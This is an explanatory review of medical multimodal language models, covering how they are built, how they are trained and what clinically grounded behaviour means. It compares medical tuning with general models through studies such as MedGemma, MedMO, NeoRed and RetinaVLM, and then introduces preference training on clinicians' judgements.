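# Clinically grounded behaviour in medical multimodal language models, and the risks of medical fine-tuning

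## What medical multimodal models are and what clinicians expect of them

A medical multimodal model is a language model that takes medical images as well as text and answers in text. The image may be a chest X-ray, a photograph of a rash, a slide of tissue or a stack of CT slices, and the text may be a question, a laboratory report or a patient's record. Developers are building these models to draft radiology reports, summarise records and answer questions about images, a task that researchers call medical visual question answering. *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models* (Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues, 2026) described their use in routine practice as nascent.

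Some of the models this report covers are general models, such as Google's Gemini, that accept medical images along with other inputs. Others began as general models and were then trained further on medical data, which is called medical tuning. Examples include Google's MedGemma and Lingshu-Med, from Alibaba's DAMO Academy. Researchers disagree about whether medical tuning brings a model closer to what clinicians expect.

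### Encoder, connector, language model

Most medical models that write free text have three parts, which Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*. An image encoder turns the pixels into numerical features. A connector converts those features into visual tokens, which have the same form as the tokens the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the visual tokens together with the question and generates an answer one token at a time.

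MedGemma's encoder has 400 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels and passes 256 tokens to the language model, according to *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025), which compares how well the two models classify disease from images. The connector can be very simple. LLaVA-Med, an early medical model from Microsoft, uses a linear projection, which is a single matrix multiplication (Li, Wong and colleagues, *LLaVA-Med*, 2023). Lingshu uses a small neural network (Xu, Chan and colleagues, *Lingshu*, 2025).

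The language model receives all its information about the image through the visual tokens. If the encoder loses a faint fracture line, the language model's medical knowledge cannot restore it. A worse problem is that the language model learned to write from text, so it can produce a fluent answer even when the visual tokens contain nothing useful.

Three-dimensional scans lose more information when they are converted into model input. The encoder of MedGemma 1.5 accepts only two-dimensional colour images, so Google's engineers cut each CT volume into slices and use the red, green and blue channels for three brightness ranges: a wide one from air to bone, one for soft tissue, and a narrow one for brain tissue and fresh bleeding. They allow at most 85 slices per question, which take up 21,760 tokens, and sample slices from longer scans at equal intervals, according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical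 Report* (2026) from Google Research and Google DeepMind. If a small lesion appears only on a skipped slice, the model receives no image of it.

### The order of training

Training usually starts with general pretraining on large collections of text and images. The encoder often comes from contrastive training, which rewards it for matching an image to its caption. Developers then use instruction tuning, in which they show the model requests paired with the answers they want. Many then add preference training, which Thirunavukarasu and colleagues describe as using human ratings to train a separate reward model, then tuning the main model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and answer risky ones with care, belongs to the same phase, and medical tuning comes last.

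LLaVA-Med shows what the last step involves. Li and colleagues started from LLaVA, a general model that could already hold a conversation about a picture. First they froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector, on 600,000 images and captions from biomedical articles. Then they unfroze the language model and trained it on conversations about 60,000 images. GPT-4 wrote those conversations from the captions and surrounding text, without seeing the images, so some of the answers in them may contain facts that the images don't show. GPT-4 also graded the results on 193 questions, relative to its own reference answers. The original LLaVA scored 36.1. The score fell to 23.3 after the first stage, which had taught the model to caption images but made it worse at answering questions, and rose to 50.2 after the conversation stage.

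Xu and colleagues used a similar approach with more data, about five million samples. They first trained the encoder and connector on short captions with the language model frozen, then trained the whole model on richer captions, and finally on clinical tasks such as diagnosis and report writing. They mixed general data into the later stages to preserve the model's general abilities.

MedGemma departs from the usual order because its medical training began before instruction training. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google built the 4-billion-parameter version from the *pretrained* Gemma 3. Google first retrained the encoder on a mix that included more than 33 million medical image–text pairs, nearly all from patches of tissue slides, but gave these pairs only 2% of the weight. It then re-adapted the language model to the altered encoder, with medical images weighted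 at 10%. Instruction-style training followed, using distillation (imitating a larger teacher model) and reinforcement learning.

A clean way to measure the effect of medical tuning is to compare a medically tuned model with the model it started from, such as LLaVA-Med with LLaVA. MedGemma 4B and the ordinary chat version of Gemma 3 4B share a pretrained model, but each then had its own instruction training, so a difference between them could come from the medical data or from the separate training runs.

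Developers also choose how much of the model to change. Full fine-tuning, used in the later stages of Lingshu-Med, adjusts every parameter. It takes a lot of memory and produces another full-sized model for each medical version. Low-rank adaptation needs less memory because it leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of them. If *W* is a weight matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns, the tuned model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and the rank *r* is small, such as 16. Training then sets *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *dk*. At rank 16, a square matrix 2,560 wide, the width of MedGemma 4B's language model, requires 81,920 numbers instead of 6,553,600, a factor of 80 fewer. Removing the correction restores the starting model exactly. The rank limits the form of the change but not its strength, so a correction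 with few parameters can still alter behaviour considerably.

### What counts as clinically grounded

The phrase "clinically grounded" has no settled definition. In *MedGround* (2026), grounding means tying a clinical claim to a specific region of the image. *Towards Clinically Interpretable Ophthalmic VQA via Spatially-Grounded Lesion Evidence* (2026) applies a similar idea to eye disease and scores the type and location of the lesion separately from the answer. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026) rates test questions on two kinds of grounding. Visual grounding is how precisely a question refers to a marked region, and semantic grounding concerns how much medical knowledge the question demands. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) uses a causal criterion, under which a model is visually reliant if removing the image or making it uninformative changes its prediction.

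A model can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. For example, it might draw a box around the correct lobe of the lung after the wording of the question had already settled its answer. Mehmood and colleagues similarly note that attention maps and written rationales do not by themselves demonstrate faithful reasoning. All four definitions also leave out professional conduct, so a model that locates every lesion could still help a doctor falsify the report.

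A wider working definition is that clinically grounded answers rest on the patient's actual evidence and meet the professional standards that apply to a clinician. Seven behaviours make it testable:

1. The answer depends on this patient's image and record. If a tester substitutes a scan with different findings, the answer changes.
2. It survives rewording. "Is there pneumonia?" and "Does this film show pneumonia?" get the same reply.
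3. It admits insufficient or mismatched evidence, such as a blurred film, or a knee X-ray attached to a question about the lungs.
4. It keeps to objective findings when a patient's account contradicts them.
5. It is the same across demographic groups, except where age, sex or ancestry bears on the medicine.
6. It avoids the most harmful errors first.
7. It refuses unethical requests and offers a safe alternative.

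Most of this list follows from two documents that researchers and health ministries already use, though no professional body has issued the list itself. The American Medical Association (AMA) describes its nine Principles of Medical Ethics, last revised in June 2001, as standards of conduct for physicians, not laws. The World Health Organization (WHO) addresses large multimodal models directly in its guidance *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), which its *artificial intelligence* page now lists under the date 25 March 2025. Regulators' rules for medical devices are separate.

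Relying on the patient's evidence falls under the AMA's first principle, competent care. The third behaviour, admitting the limits of the evidence, draws on the second principle, honesty in all professional interactions, and on the fifth, which requires physicians to obtain consultation when indicated. According to WHO, admitting these limits also matters in practice because false answers look just like true ones, and clinicians who work with automated advice tend to overlook errors they should have caught (automation bias). A doctor may therefore not notice when a model has guessed from a poor-quality film.

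Rewording a question can change a model's diagnosis but seldom changes a physician's, so the AMA does not address it. WHO lists inconsistent responses to different prompts as a risk, but under clerical work rather than diagnosis. Google's developers reported that changing the prompts sometimes had a significant effect on MedGemma 1.5's benchmark scores. They tuned the prompts by hand before testing, whereas a doctor on a ward will type a question without tuning it.

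The two bodies agree on equal treatment. The AMA's ninth principle supports access to care for all people, and WHO asks that AI not encode biases that disadvantage identifiable groups. WHO also warns that most health data come from high-income settings, and that models built on adult data may generalise poorly to children. A test of equal treatment has to change details that ought not to matter while holding the clinical facts constant. It cannot simply demand identical answers for all patients, because a child and an eighty-year-old with the same cough may need different advice.

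The fourth and sixth behaviours have less support. Neither document covers what a physician should do when a patient's story and the scan disagree, so the rule follows only from competence and the duty to apply scientific knowledge. The rule should be limited to what the scan shows, because the patient remains the best source on pain, breathlessness and when they began. WHO lists "epistemic injustice" among the risks when patients use these models, and a model that generally dismissed patients' accounts would be a fair example of it.

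The AMA's eighth principle makes responsibility to the patient paramount, and WHO includes human safety among its six principles, but neither ranks errors by how harmful they are. Ranking matters because it affects when a model should raise an alarm. If missing a disease does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, a model should raise the alarm whenever the chance of disease exceeds one in ten to minimise expected harm. A model that maximises plain accuracy would wait until the chance exceeded one in two, and would miss many sick people.

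*Towards Safe Large Language Models for Medicine* (Han, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) connects the AMA's nine principles to refusal in text-only models. It defines a language model as meeting medical safety standards if its output is consistent with the principles, and it presents a set of 900 harmful medical requests built around them. One is a request for ways a physician can manipulate laboratory results to cover up a medical error. In the paper's example of a safe reply, the model declines, calls the act unethical and illegal, and tells the physician to follow proper procedures and report the error.

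Han and colleagues' definition is convenient but does not fit exactly. The AMA's sixth principle gives physicians the freedom to choose whom to serve, which does not apply to software. Their scoring also covers less than the seventh behaviour requires, because it measures only how far a model complies with a harmful request, on a scale from 1 to 5. A curt refusal can score as well as one that points to the right procedure, and a model that refused everything, including legitimate questions, would get a perfect mark.

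### One X-ray, four answers

In an invented case, a man of sixty has had a fever and a cough for three days. He says a clinic told him last week that his lungs were clear. His chest X-ray, a single frontal view, shows a white patch low in the right lung, and he does have pneumonia. His doctor uploads the X-ray and the notes and asks, "Is there pneumonia?"

A grounded answer might be: "Probably. There is an opacity in the right lower lung, and with fever and cough the most likely cause is infection. One frontal view cannot exclude partial collapse or a tumour. I would compare it with last week's film if that is available, and repeat the X-ray if the opacity does not clear." The opacity comes from the film and the likelihood of infection from the notes, and the doctor can check both. This answer treats the clinic's verdict as something to follow up, whereas a careless reader would have taken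 it as evidence against what the film shows.

Three ungrounded answers to the same question:

| Answer | Correct? | Where it comes from | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, there is pneumonia." | Yes, by luck | Wording that usually preceded "yes" in the training data | Substitute a healthy person's X-ray; the answer is still "yes" |
| "No. His lungs were clear last week." | No | The patient's account, which has overridden the film | Delete his remark; the answer changes |
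| "No. The whiteness is fluid around the left lung, from heart failure." | No | A plausible finding that is in neither the film nor the notes | Have a radiologist check each stated finding |

Lucky answers are the hardest to catch because an ordinary test marks them right. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* warns that in chest X-ray datasets, the answer to certain phrasings of a question is almost always "yes", so a model can learn to answer from the phrasing without finding the disease. If "yes" is the correct answer to 80 of 100 test questions, a model that always says "yes" scores 80% without using the image. Xu and colleagues cut yes/no questions to 5% of the data for their reinforcement learning experiments because of a related imbalance.

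Rewording the question does not show whether a model uses the image, since a model that always answers "yes" is consistent. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Conviction Without Evidence* that the stability of a medical model's verdicts is independent of its visual grounding. Testing for grounding requires changing the image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* compares five conditions: the real image, a blank one, one with its pixels shuffled, no image at all, and a deceptively similar image retrieved from elsewhere. Accuracy that persists without the real image must come from the text.

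### Three views of the remedy

Researchers differ on how to get models to give grounded answers rather than a "yes" that is right by luck. Some say developers should tune models on medical data because general models, as Google's MedGemma team put it, can lack nuanced medical understanding. Others say developers should train them on clinicians' judgements, with doctors rating answers or writing the criteria for a good one, because models learn little from captions and exam questions about how to behave with a patient. A third group would leave general models untuned and rely on their broad ability. Google's figures give some support to both the first view and the third. Gemini 3 Pro, a general model, scored 74.4% on MedXpertQA, a set of hard specialist questions, while the medically tuned MedGemma 1.5 4B scored 26.4%. But MedGemma did better at grading diabetic eye disease from photographs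 of the retina, scoring 76.8% to Gemini's 63.4%. MedGemma 1.5 4B is a small model and Google's report classes Gemini 3 Pro as a large one, so neither gap shows the effect of tuning alone.

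## The case for medical tuning: teaching a model the clinical meaning of images

General models learn from enormous collections of web images that include few scans, so they have few examples from which to learn the small differences between scans that matter to a patient. People who build medical models also have little public data to work with. Wald, Hamamci and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding*, counted about 78,000 public pairs of three-dimensional scans and reports. CLIP, the OpenAI model whose method most image–text training still follows, learned from 400 million image–text pairs, and the later SigLIP 2 learned from 12 billion. Hospitals have plenty of scans with reports, but privacy concerns keep most of them out of public datasets.

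A model can have medical knowledge in words and still be unable to interpret medical images. *Specialized curricula for training vision language models in retinal image analysis* (Holland, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o could explain how the stages of a common eye disease differ but could not tell them apart in scans. The paper concludes that developers must train models directly to link images with their clinical meaning. This training, called medical semantic alignment, makes a model's internal representation of an image match the clinical meaning of the text describing it.

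### Matching scans to reports

Alignment usually begins with contrastive training. CLIP is the standard example, and *Vision Language Models in Medicine* (2025), a survey, lists BioViL as an adaptation of it for biomedical images and text. The method works on a batch of patients at a time, each with one image and one report:

1. An image encoder turns each image into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder does the same for each report. Both scale their vectors to length one.
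2. The program computes the similarity of every image to every report, as the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.
3. It divides each similarity by a small number called the temperature, which magnifies the differences, and converts the results into probabilities that add up to one across the batch.
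4. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the patient's own report. Training adjusts the encoders to lower it, and also does the same in the other direction, from reports to images.

For image *i*, write *s*ᵢⱼ for its similarity to report *j* and *τ* for the temperature. The loss is then

*L*ᵢ = −ln [ exp(*s*ᵢᵢ / *τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ / *τ*) ]

where the sum runs over all the reports in the batch.

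Suppose the X-ray of the sixty-year-old man with pneumonia is in a batch with three reports, and the temperature is 0.1.

| Report | Similarity to his X-ray | exp(similarity / 0.1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own | 0.8 | 2,981 | 0.731 |
| Another patient's, also pneumonia | 0.7 | 1,097 | 0.269 |
| An unrelated one | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.0007 |

The loss is −ln 0.731, or about 0.31, and reducing it to zero requires pushing the other pneumonia report away from the patient's film. That report describes the film fairly well, but the loss treats it as wrong. The strength of the push equals the report's probability divided by the temperature, so training pushes the pneumonia report away about 400 times as hard as the unrelated one. As the encoders get better at recognising pneumonia, more of the push falls on reports that correctly match the film.

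This problem seldom arises with web photographs, because two random captions rarely describe the same thing. In medicine, the same limited set of common findings recurs across reports. If a third of the films in a batch of 64 are normal, about twenty other normal reports count as errors for each normal film.

One remedy is to soften the target by sharing it among reports according to how far their findings overlap. Developers can extract the findings from each report with a standard medical vocabulary, which lists "enlarged heart" and "cardiomegaly" as the same concept. If the man's own report had a target of 0.7 and the other pneumonia report 0.3, the probabilities in the table would already be nearly right, and training would draw the second report only slightly closer. But mistakes in the extraction carry over into the targets. If the extraction program misses the "no" in "no effusion",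 training will pull together reports with opposite meanings.

Another remedy is to match parts of the image to phrases in the report. A single vector for a whole report blends all its findings, so a small but important one can get lost. If the encoder keeps a separate vector for each patch of the image, training can compare "opacity in the right lower lung" with the patches where the opacity lies and "normal heart size" with different ones. *Multimodal Medical Image Binding via Shared Text Embeddings* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes MGCA, a chest X-ray model that aligns images and reports at several levels of detail. The paper's own model, M³Bind, uses text to connect types of data that nobody has paired. Linking X-rays, CT, retinal images, heart tracings and tissue slides directly would take ten separate alignments. M³Bind instead aligns the text embeddings of five existing models,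 so that an X-ray and a CT scan with similar descriptions end up near each other.

Wald and colleagues choose their wrong answers more carefully. They had a language model divide each report into eight clinical sections and mark every sentence as normal or abnormal. Training then presents a finding together with its negation, such as "nodule" and "no nodule", and rewards the encoder for choosing the one that fits the scan. Findings that the patient does not have are taken from other patients' reports, but only for sections where this patient's report lists nothing abnormal. A second report of the same pneumonia can therefore never serve as a wrong answer in this loss. They designed the loss for a different purpose, to prepare encoders trained on long reports for the short prompts used in testing. They also give equal weight to the ordinary contrastive loss, which still treats other patients'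 reports of the same disease as wrong answers.

### The modality gap

Contrastive training can teach a model to match images with their reports and still leave images and texts far apart in the shared space. Before training, the two encoders have random weights, and each maps its inputs to its own narrow region of that space. Training does not merge the two regions, and researchers call the remaining distance the modality gap.

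The loss permits this because it depends only on differences between similarities. Subtracting 0.6 from all three similarities in the table would lower the score of the man's own report to 0.2 but leave the probabilities and the loss unchanged. *Closing the Gap in Multimodal Medical Representation Alignment* (Grassucci, Cicchetti and Comminiello, 2026) reports this effect in practice. After encoders were trained on 65,420 radiology images and captions from open-access articles, the average similarity between an image and its own caption was 0.20, which is an angle of nearly 80 degrees.

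Grassucci and colleagues added two terms to the loss. The first penalises the squared distance between an image and its caption. Used alone, it could pull all the images and captions into one small region where unrelated cases overlap, so the second term spreads the midpoints of the image–caption pairs across the space. With both terms, the similarity of true pairs rose to 0.54, and the distance between the centre of the images and the centre of the texts fell from 0.40 to 0.12. Fixing the temperature at 0.07, instead of letting training adjust it, had already reduced that distance to 0.14.

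The correct caption appeared among the first ten results in 81.8% of searches, up from 74.4% with the ordinary loss, but it came first in 38.9%, down from 39.5%. Scores for model-written captions of the images changed by less than half a point. A tighter space may therefore help a radiologist browse similar cases, but these results give no reason to expect it to help a model that must produce a single description.

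A more basic objection to alignment scores is that high similarity between a report and its image may not mean the report is clinically correct. Ghafoor, Seo and colleagues (2027), in *SMILE*, tuned several models to describe liver ultrasound and measured how similar each generated report was to its image, but they state that they do not treat this similarity as evidence of clinical correctness. The scores came from MedCLIP, an encoder trained on chest X-rays that may miss fine differences in ultrasound.

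Their results on a public dataset show how misleading the similarity score can be. Reports from a small Qwen model scored 0.48, and reports from the medically tuned MedMO-4B scored 0.45. Yet the Qwen reports mentioned only 5% of the clinical terms they should have contained, while the MedMO reports mentioned 59%. Even these percentages overstate how accurate the reports are, because a mention of the bile ducts counts whether the report describes them as dilated or normal, so someone still has to check the findings themselves.

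### Alignment inside the language model

An answer can be ungrounded even when the encoder is well aligned, because the language model may not use what the encoder passes to it. Some developers therefore apply the contrastive loss inside the language model. *NeoRed* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this for chest X-rays of newborns. Pneumonia, respiratory distress syndrome and fluid retained after birth can cast very similar shadows in the same part of the lungs, so doctors also use the patient's history to tell them apart. For example, a premature baby of very low weight is more likely to have respiratory distress syndrome. NeoRed takes the X-ray together with 21 clinical facts and writes an imaging conclusion and a diagnosis.

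During training, the visual tokens pass through every layer of the language model, and the program averages their last-layer representations. It does the same for the words in the radiologist's imaging conclusion. The contrastive loss is lower when a baby's image average is closer to the average for its own conclusion than to those for other babies in the batch. Liu and colleagues call this visual semantic alignment and add the loss, at half weight, to the usual loss for predicting the next word.

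Besides visual semantic alignment, NeoRed has two more additions. One starts the model off with neonatologists' views on which evidence matters most for each disease, and the other penalises disagreement between the report and the model's internal diagnosis. Liu and colleagues trained versions of the model with one of the three additions removed. Removing alignment caused the largest fall in ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a generated report shares with the reference report, from 53.29 to 51.60. Precision, the share of the model's diagnoses that were right, barely changed, falling from 64.62% to 64.53%. Liu and colleagues say that alignment mainly improved the language scores, and they found that the other two additions mattered more for diagnosis. Alignment made the reports read more like the radiologists' own, but there is little evidence that it made them more accurate.

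Training on data from newborns mattered far more than any of the additions. In the hospital that supplied the training data, NeoRed reached an F1 score of 65.19 for diagnosis. F1 combines precision with the share of true cases found, and 100 is perfect. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model with no extra training, scored 24.25. The four medical models that Liu and colleagues tested without further tuning all scored below 10. Most such models have learned mainly from adult data, and that medical training did not help here.

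At a second hospital with a different mix of diseases, NeoRed's score fell to 39.28 while Qwen3-VL-8B's rose to 34.32, cutting NeoRed's lead from 41 points to five. Some of what NeoRed learned was evidently specific to the first hospital, such as how its staff word their reports or which babies they treat.

### From captions to staged training

Contrastive training teaches a model which text belongs with which image. To answer a doctor's question, a model also needs instruction tuning on questions and answers, and good ones are scarce. For LLaVA-Med, GPT-4 eased the shortage by writing conversations from image captions. This introduced noise, because captions are written for readers of the article and can mention things the image doesn't show. One caption in the collection that Grassucci and colleagues used begins by describing a three-year-old with visual difficulties. If a training question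 based on that caption asked about the child's symptoms, it would reward the model for guessing something it couldn't see in the image.

*MedMO* (Deria, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) credits LLaVA-Med with foundational progress but faults its noisy data and narrow range of image types. The paper also criticises later projects that train on the output of large commercial models, since the new model can copy findings that the commercial model invented. Newer projects have tried to improve the data and teach skills in a deliberate order.

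Google's MedGemma has gone through three versions in this way. MedGemma 1.5 added whole CT and MRI scans, entire tissue slides and comparisons between a patient's X-rays over time. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* says that accuracy in classifying conditions rose by 11 percentage points on MRI and 3 on CT over the first version. On whole tissue slides, macro F1, which gives every category equal weight, rose by 47%. Because both versions are medically tuned, these gains show what more training on a particular kind of image can do, but not how MedGemma compares with a model that has had no medical tuning.

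The newest version, MedGemma 2, came out on 3 December 2026. Mohta and Golden (2026), in *Introducing MedGemma 2*, call it Google's most advanced open model for health AI. Faisal (2026), in *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet*, reports that it can search patient records and use outside tools, and that it comes in two sizes, one for hospital servers and one that runs offline on a phone. The smaller one correctly answers 82.3% of the questions in MedQA, a set of written medical exam questions, compared with 69.1% for its predecessor, according to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026). The gain is large, but MedQA has no images. Google also built MedGemma 2 on the newer Gemma 4, so the gain can't be attributed to better medical training alone.

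In *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026), Google presents these models as starting points for developers to evaluate and adapt, not as finished clinical products.

MedMO allows a more direct comparison, because Deria and colleagues report results for their starting model beside those of the tuned one. They started from Qwen3-VL-8B and trained it in four stages, which took 25 days on 64 graphics processors:

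1. 18.5 million medical images with text, at moderate resolution, for general medical knowledge.
2. 3 million better-annotated samples at higher resolution, some with boxes drawn around lesions or cells.
3. 4.3 million instructions and answers, covering diagnosis, captions and report summaries.
4. Reinforcement learning on 300,000 samples.

The last stage uses rewards that a program can calculate, unlike preference training, which relies on judges' opinions. For localisation, the program pairs each box the model draws with a true box and scores how closely they agree in position and overlap. It then subtracts penalties for missed lesions and for boxes drawn where there is no lesion.

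| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B | MedMO-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven image question sets, average | 48.8% | 62.5% |
| PathVQA (tissue slides) | 14.6% | 56.3% |
| SLAKE (mostly radiology) | 47.3% | 81.6% |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 64.1% | 64.7% |
| MedQA (text only) | 66.1% | 90.4% |
| Locating bacteria | 9.2% | 54.6% |
| Locating findings on chest X-rays | 16.4% | 8.8% |

For the two localisation tests, the score is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover.

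PathVQA and SLAKE account for about four-fifths of the average gain of 13.7 points on image questions, while the gain on VQA-RAD was only 0.6 points. The starting model's score on PathVQA is also suspiciously low, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older and slightly smaller model from the same family, scored 44.1% on the same test. The newer model is unlikely to be so much worse at pathology, so it probably lost many of its marks for the form of its answers. Some of the PathVQA gain therefore probably came from learning the expected form, which is useful but is not the clinical knowledge that the builders say general models lack.

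The localisation results are the best evidence that MedMO learned something about images, because bounding boxes are hard to guess from the wording of a question and the score for bacteria rose sixfold. The score for chest X-rays fell, however. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 13.3%, still below the untuned model's score.

The order of the stages mattered too. After the first and largest stage, which used 18.5 million medical samples, average accuracy fell from the starting model's 54.5% to 32.9% on text questions and from 48.8% to 47.3% on image questions. Both recovered in the later stages, reaching 64.5% and 60.9% after instruction tuning. LLaVA-Med's performance had also dipped after its caption stage. Deria and colleagues attribute the shifts between stages to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model could do before.

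Park, Kim and colleagues argue in *MEDIC-AD* that broad medical training still leaves out skills that clinicians use every day. They started from Lingshu, which is already medically tuned, and added three training stages that follow a radiologist's routine of detecting, comparing and explaining. In the first stage, the model learns to score each patch of an image for signs of abnormality and to give more weight to the suspicious patches. In the second, it learns to compare two scans of the same patient to tell whether a disease has worsened, improved or stayed the same. In the third, it learns to draw a heatmap of the abnormal region, using outlines of lesions as the correct answers. A doctor can check the heatmap at a glance, but a separate part of the model draws it, so a well-placed heatmap does not prove that the written answer came from the same evidence.

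All of these figures come from the models' own builders, and independent tests of LLaVA-Med and MedGemma have been more mixed.

### A specialist course in one eye disease

The strongest evidence for medical tuning comes from a much narrower project. Holland and colleagues studied age-related macular degeneration, the leading cause of blindness in the elderly, using optical coherence tomography, a scan that shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. Before collecting any training data, they worked with a large team of ophthalmologists to write down what a useful assistant would have to do: recognise the signs of the disease, work out the stage from them, and decide how urgently the patient needs a specialist.

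Holland and colleagues built their model, RetinaVLM, by joining an image encoder trained on retinal scans to Llama 3, a general language model with 8 billion parameters. They froze both and trained only the connector between them, a single layer of about 8 million parameters. This training had two parts.

The first part covered the basic signs, using 41,926 scans from a hospital eye unit in Southampton. Labelling each scan by hand would have taken too long, so a program sorted them into 40 groups of similar images. Senior ophthalmologists looked at 20 scans from each group and labelled the whole group when most of the 20 shared a feature, such as fluid under the retina. A language model then turned the labels and basic patient details into 408,545 simple questions and answers. Holland and colleagues call the model at this stage RetinaVLM-Base.

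The second part, which produced RetinaVLM-Specialist, used only 330 of those scans. Two ophthalmologists, with three and ten years of experience, wrote a full report on each, much more detailed than the notes they would make in a clinic. GPT-4o turned the reports into 71,165 questions, about 216 per scan, many about how particular signs lead to a stage or a referral. As with LLaVA-Med, the model writing the questions worked from text alone, but here specialists had written the text about each scan specifically for teaching.

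Holland and colleagues compared RetinaVLM-Base and RetinaVLM-Specialist with GPT-4o (as of May 2024), two general-purpose medical models, LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo, and junior ophthalmologists. In the first test, each model wrote a report on 276 new scans and assigned one of six stages, from healthy to active late disease. Two senior ophthalmologists, with 25 and 32 years of experience, settled any disagreements over the correct stage. RetinaVLM-Specialist had an F1 score of 0.63, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o and RetinaVLM-Base both scored about 0.3, and LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo did worse. The junior ophthalmologists scored 0.78.

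The senior ophthalmologists then rated 84 reports on 28 scans without knowing who or what had written them. They judged 18 of RetinaVLM-Specialist's 28 reports correct, compared with 4 of GPT-4o's and 25 of the junior ophthalmologists'. GPT-4o used the right vocabulary, which made its reports look professional, but it kept describing fluid that was not there. It also missed two crucial signs of certain late stages in every scan where those signs mattered.

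The referral test is closest to a real decision. It involved 95 patients whom opticians and others had sent to the hospital as urgent, but only 29 of them needed urgent treatment.

| | Urgent patients identified (of 29) | False alarms (of 66) |
|---|---|---|
| Original referrals | 29 | 66 |
| RetinaVLM-Specialist | 23 | 17 |
| Junior ophthalmologists | 20 | 2 |

RetinaVLM-Specialist would have spared the clinic 49 unnecessary urgent appointments but missed six people who needed treatment within two weeks. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on how much worse it is to miss a patient than to see one unnecessarily. The model had a higher F1 score than GPT-4o (0.67 versus 0.50), while Med-Flamingo identified no urgent cases.

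The comparison with GPT-4o is limited evidence for tuning because the two systems differ in almost every respect, and the GPT-4o of May 2024 is far behind the general models of late 2026. RetinaVLM also has no untuned version to compare it with, since its connector started with random weights. RetinaVLM-Base and RetinaVLM-Specialist make a better comparison because they share an encoder, a language model and a design. The second part of the course, which used expert reports on just 330 scans, roughly doubled the staging score. Part of that gain came from RetinaVLM-Specialist always naming one of the six stages, which RetinaVLM-Base often failed to do. The second part also added training steps, but it is hard to explain the whole improvement by these two factors.

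When Holland and colleagues asked about ten individual signs, one at a time, RetinaVLM-Specialist did about as well as GPT-4o overall. It found large pockets of fluid in roughly 80% of the scans that had them but was less sensitive to small ones, and they think fixing this would require a better encoder. Its advantage over GPT-4o lay more in getting from the signs to a stage and a referral. The ophthalmologists' reports had explained that step, and the course seems to have taught it better than it taught the model to recognise individual signs.

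RetinaVLM still falls short of grounded behaviour. It sometimes reported fluid that was not in the scan and then assigned too advanced a stage. Its answers were sensitive to the wording of the question. It takes a single two-dimensional slice from one make of scanner, and in the referral test ophthalmologists had already picked out the most informative slice for it. All the patients came through the same hospital, so the test did not cover a change of hospital, which removed most of NeoRed's lead.

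RetinaVLM also recognises only one disease, macular degeneration. A few patients had fluid in the retina from diabetes or other conditions, and the model classified all of them as having macular degeneration. Covering those conditions would require more specialists to write more reports. Holland and colleagues consider this work necessary because existing training datasets rarely cover the routine skills that clinicians use to manage patients.

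## The case for training on clinicians' judgements

RetinaVLM improved most from ophthalmologists' written explanations of how they get from the signs of a disease to a decision. Some researchers think models now mainly lack this kind of judgement. In their view, models know enough medicine to pass exams but don't behave as a clinician would. They fail to ask for a missing detail, or give a firm diagnosis where a doctor would want a test. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ClinAlign* that as gains on exam-style tests level off, the harder problem is matching open-ended answers to clinicians' preferences and professional standards. If they are right, developers should train on clinicians' judgements of whole answers instead of adding more captions and exam questions. Most of the evidence comes from text-only models.

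Replies to patients' messages show the gap in conduct. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) worked with 13 primary care clinicians to identify eight themes in good replies, such as empathy, questions about symptoms and medical assessment. They estimated how often each theme appeared in replies by clinicians and by three language models with about 8 billion parameters.

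| Share of replies that | ask about symptoms | give an assessment | propose tests or treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 36% | 34% | 19% |
| Models as released | 2% | 89% | 82% |
| Models trained to imitate real replies | 2% | 23% | 26% |
| Models after preference training | 29% | 28% | 31% |

As released, the models gave an assessment in nearly nine out of ten drafts and almost never asked about symptoms. Training them to imitate clinicians' replies in 144,000 real conversations removed the excess assessments, but they began asking questions only after preference training on pairs of better and worse replies. Language-model agents, one for each theme, built those pairs, so clinicians defined good conduct rather than judging every reply.

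### Learning from pairs of answers

The older form of preference training needs a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, does without one. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for the better one. They keep a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training, and the loss compares the two:

*L* = −ln *σ*( *β* [ ln( *π*(*y*₊|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*₊|*x*) ) − ln( *π*(*y*₋|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*₋|*x*) ) ] )

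Here *x* is the question, *y*₊ the preferred answer and *y*₋ the rejected one. The model in training gives an answer probability *π*, and the frozen copy gives it probability *π*₀. The function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer has gained more probability, relative to the frozen copy, than the rejected answer has. A smaller value of the constant *β* lets the model drift further from the copy.

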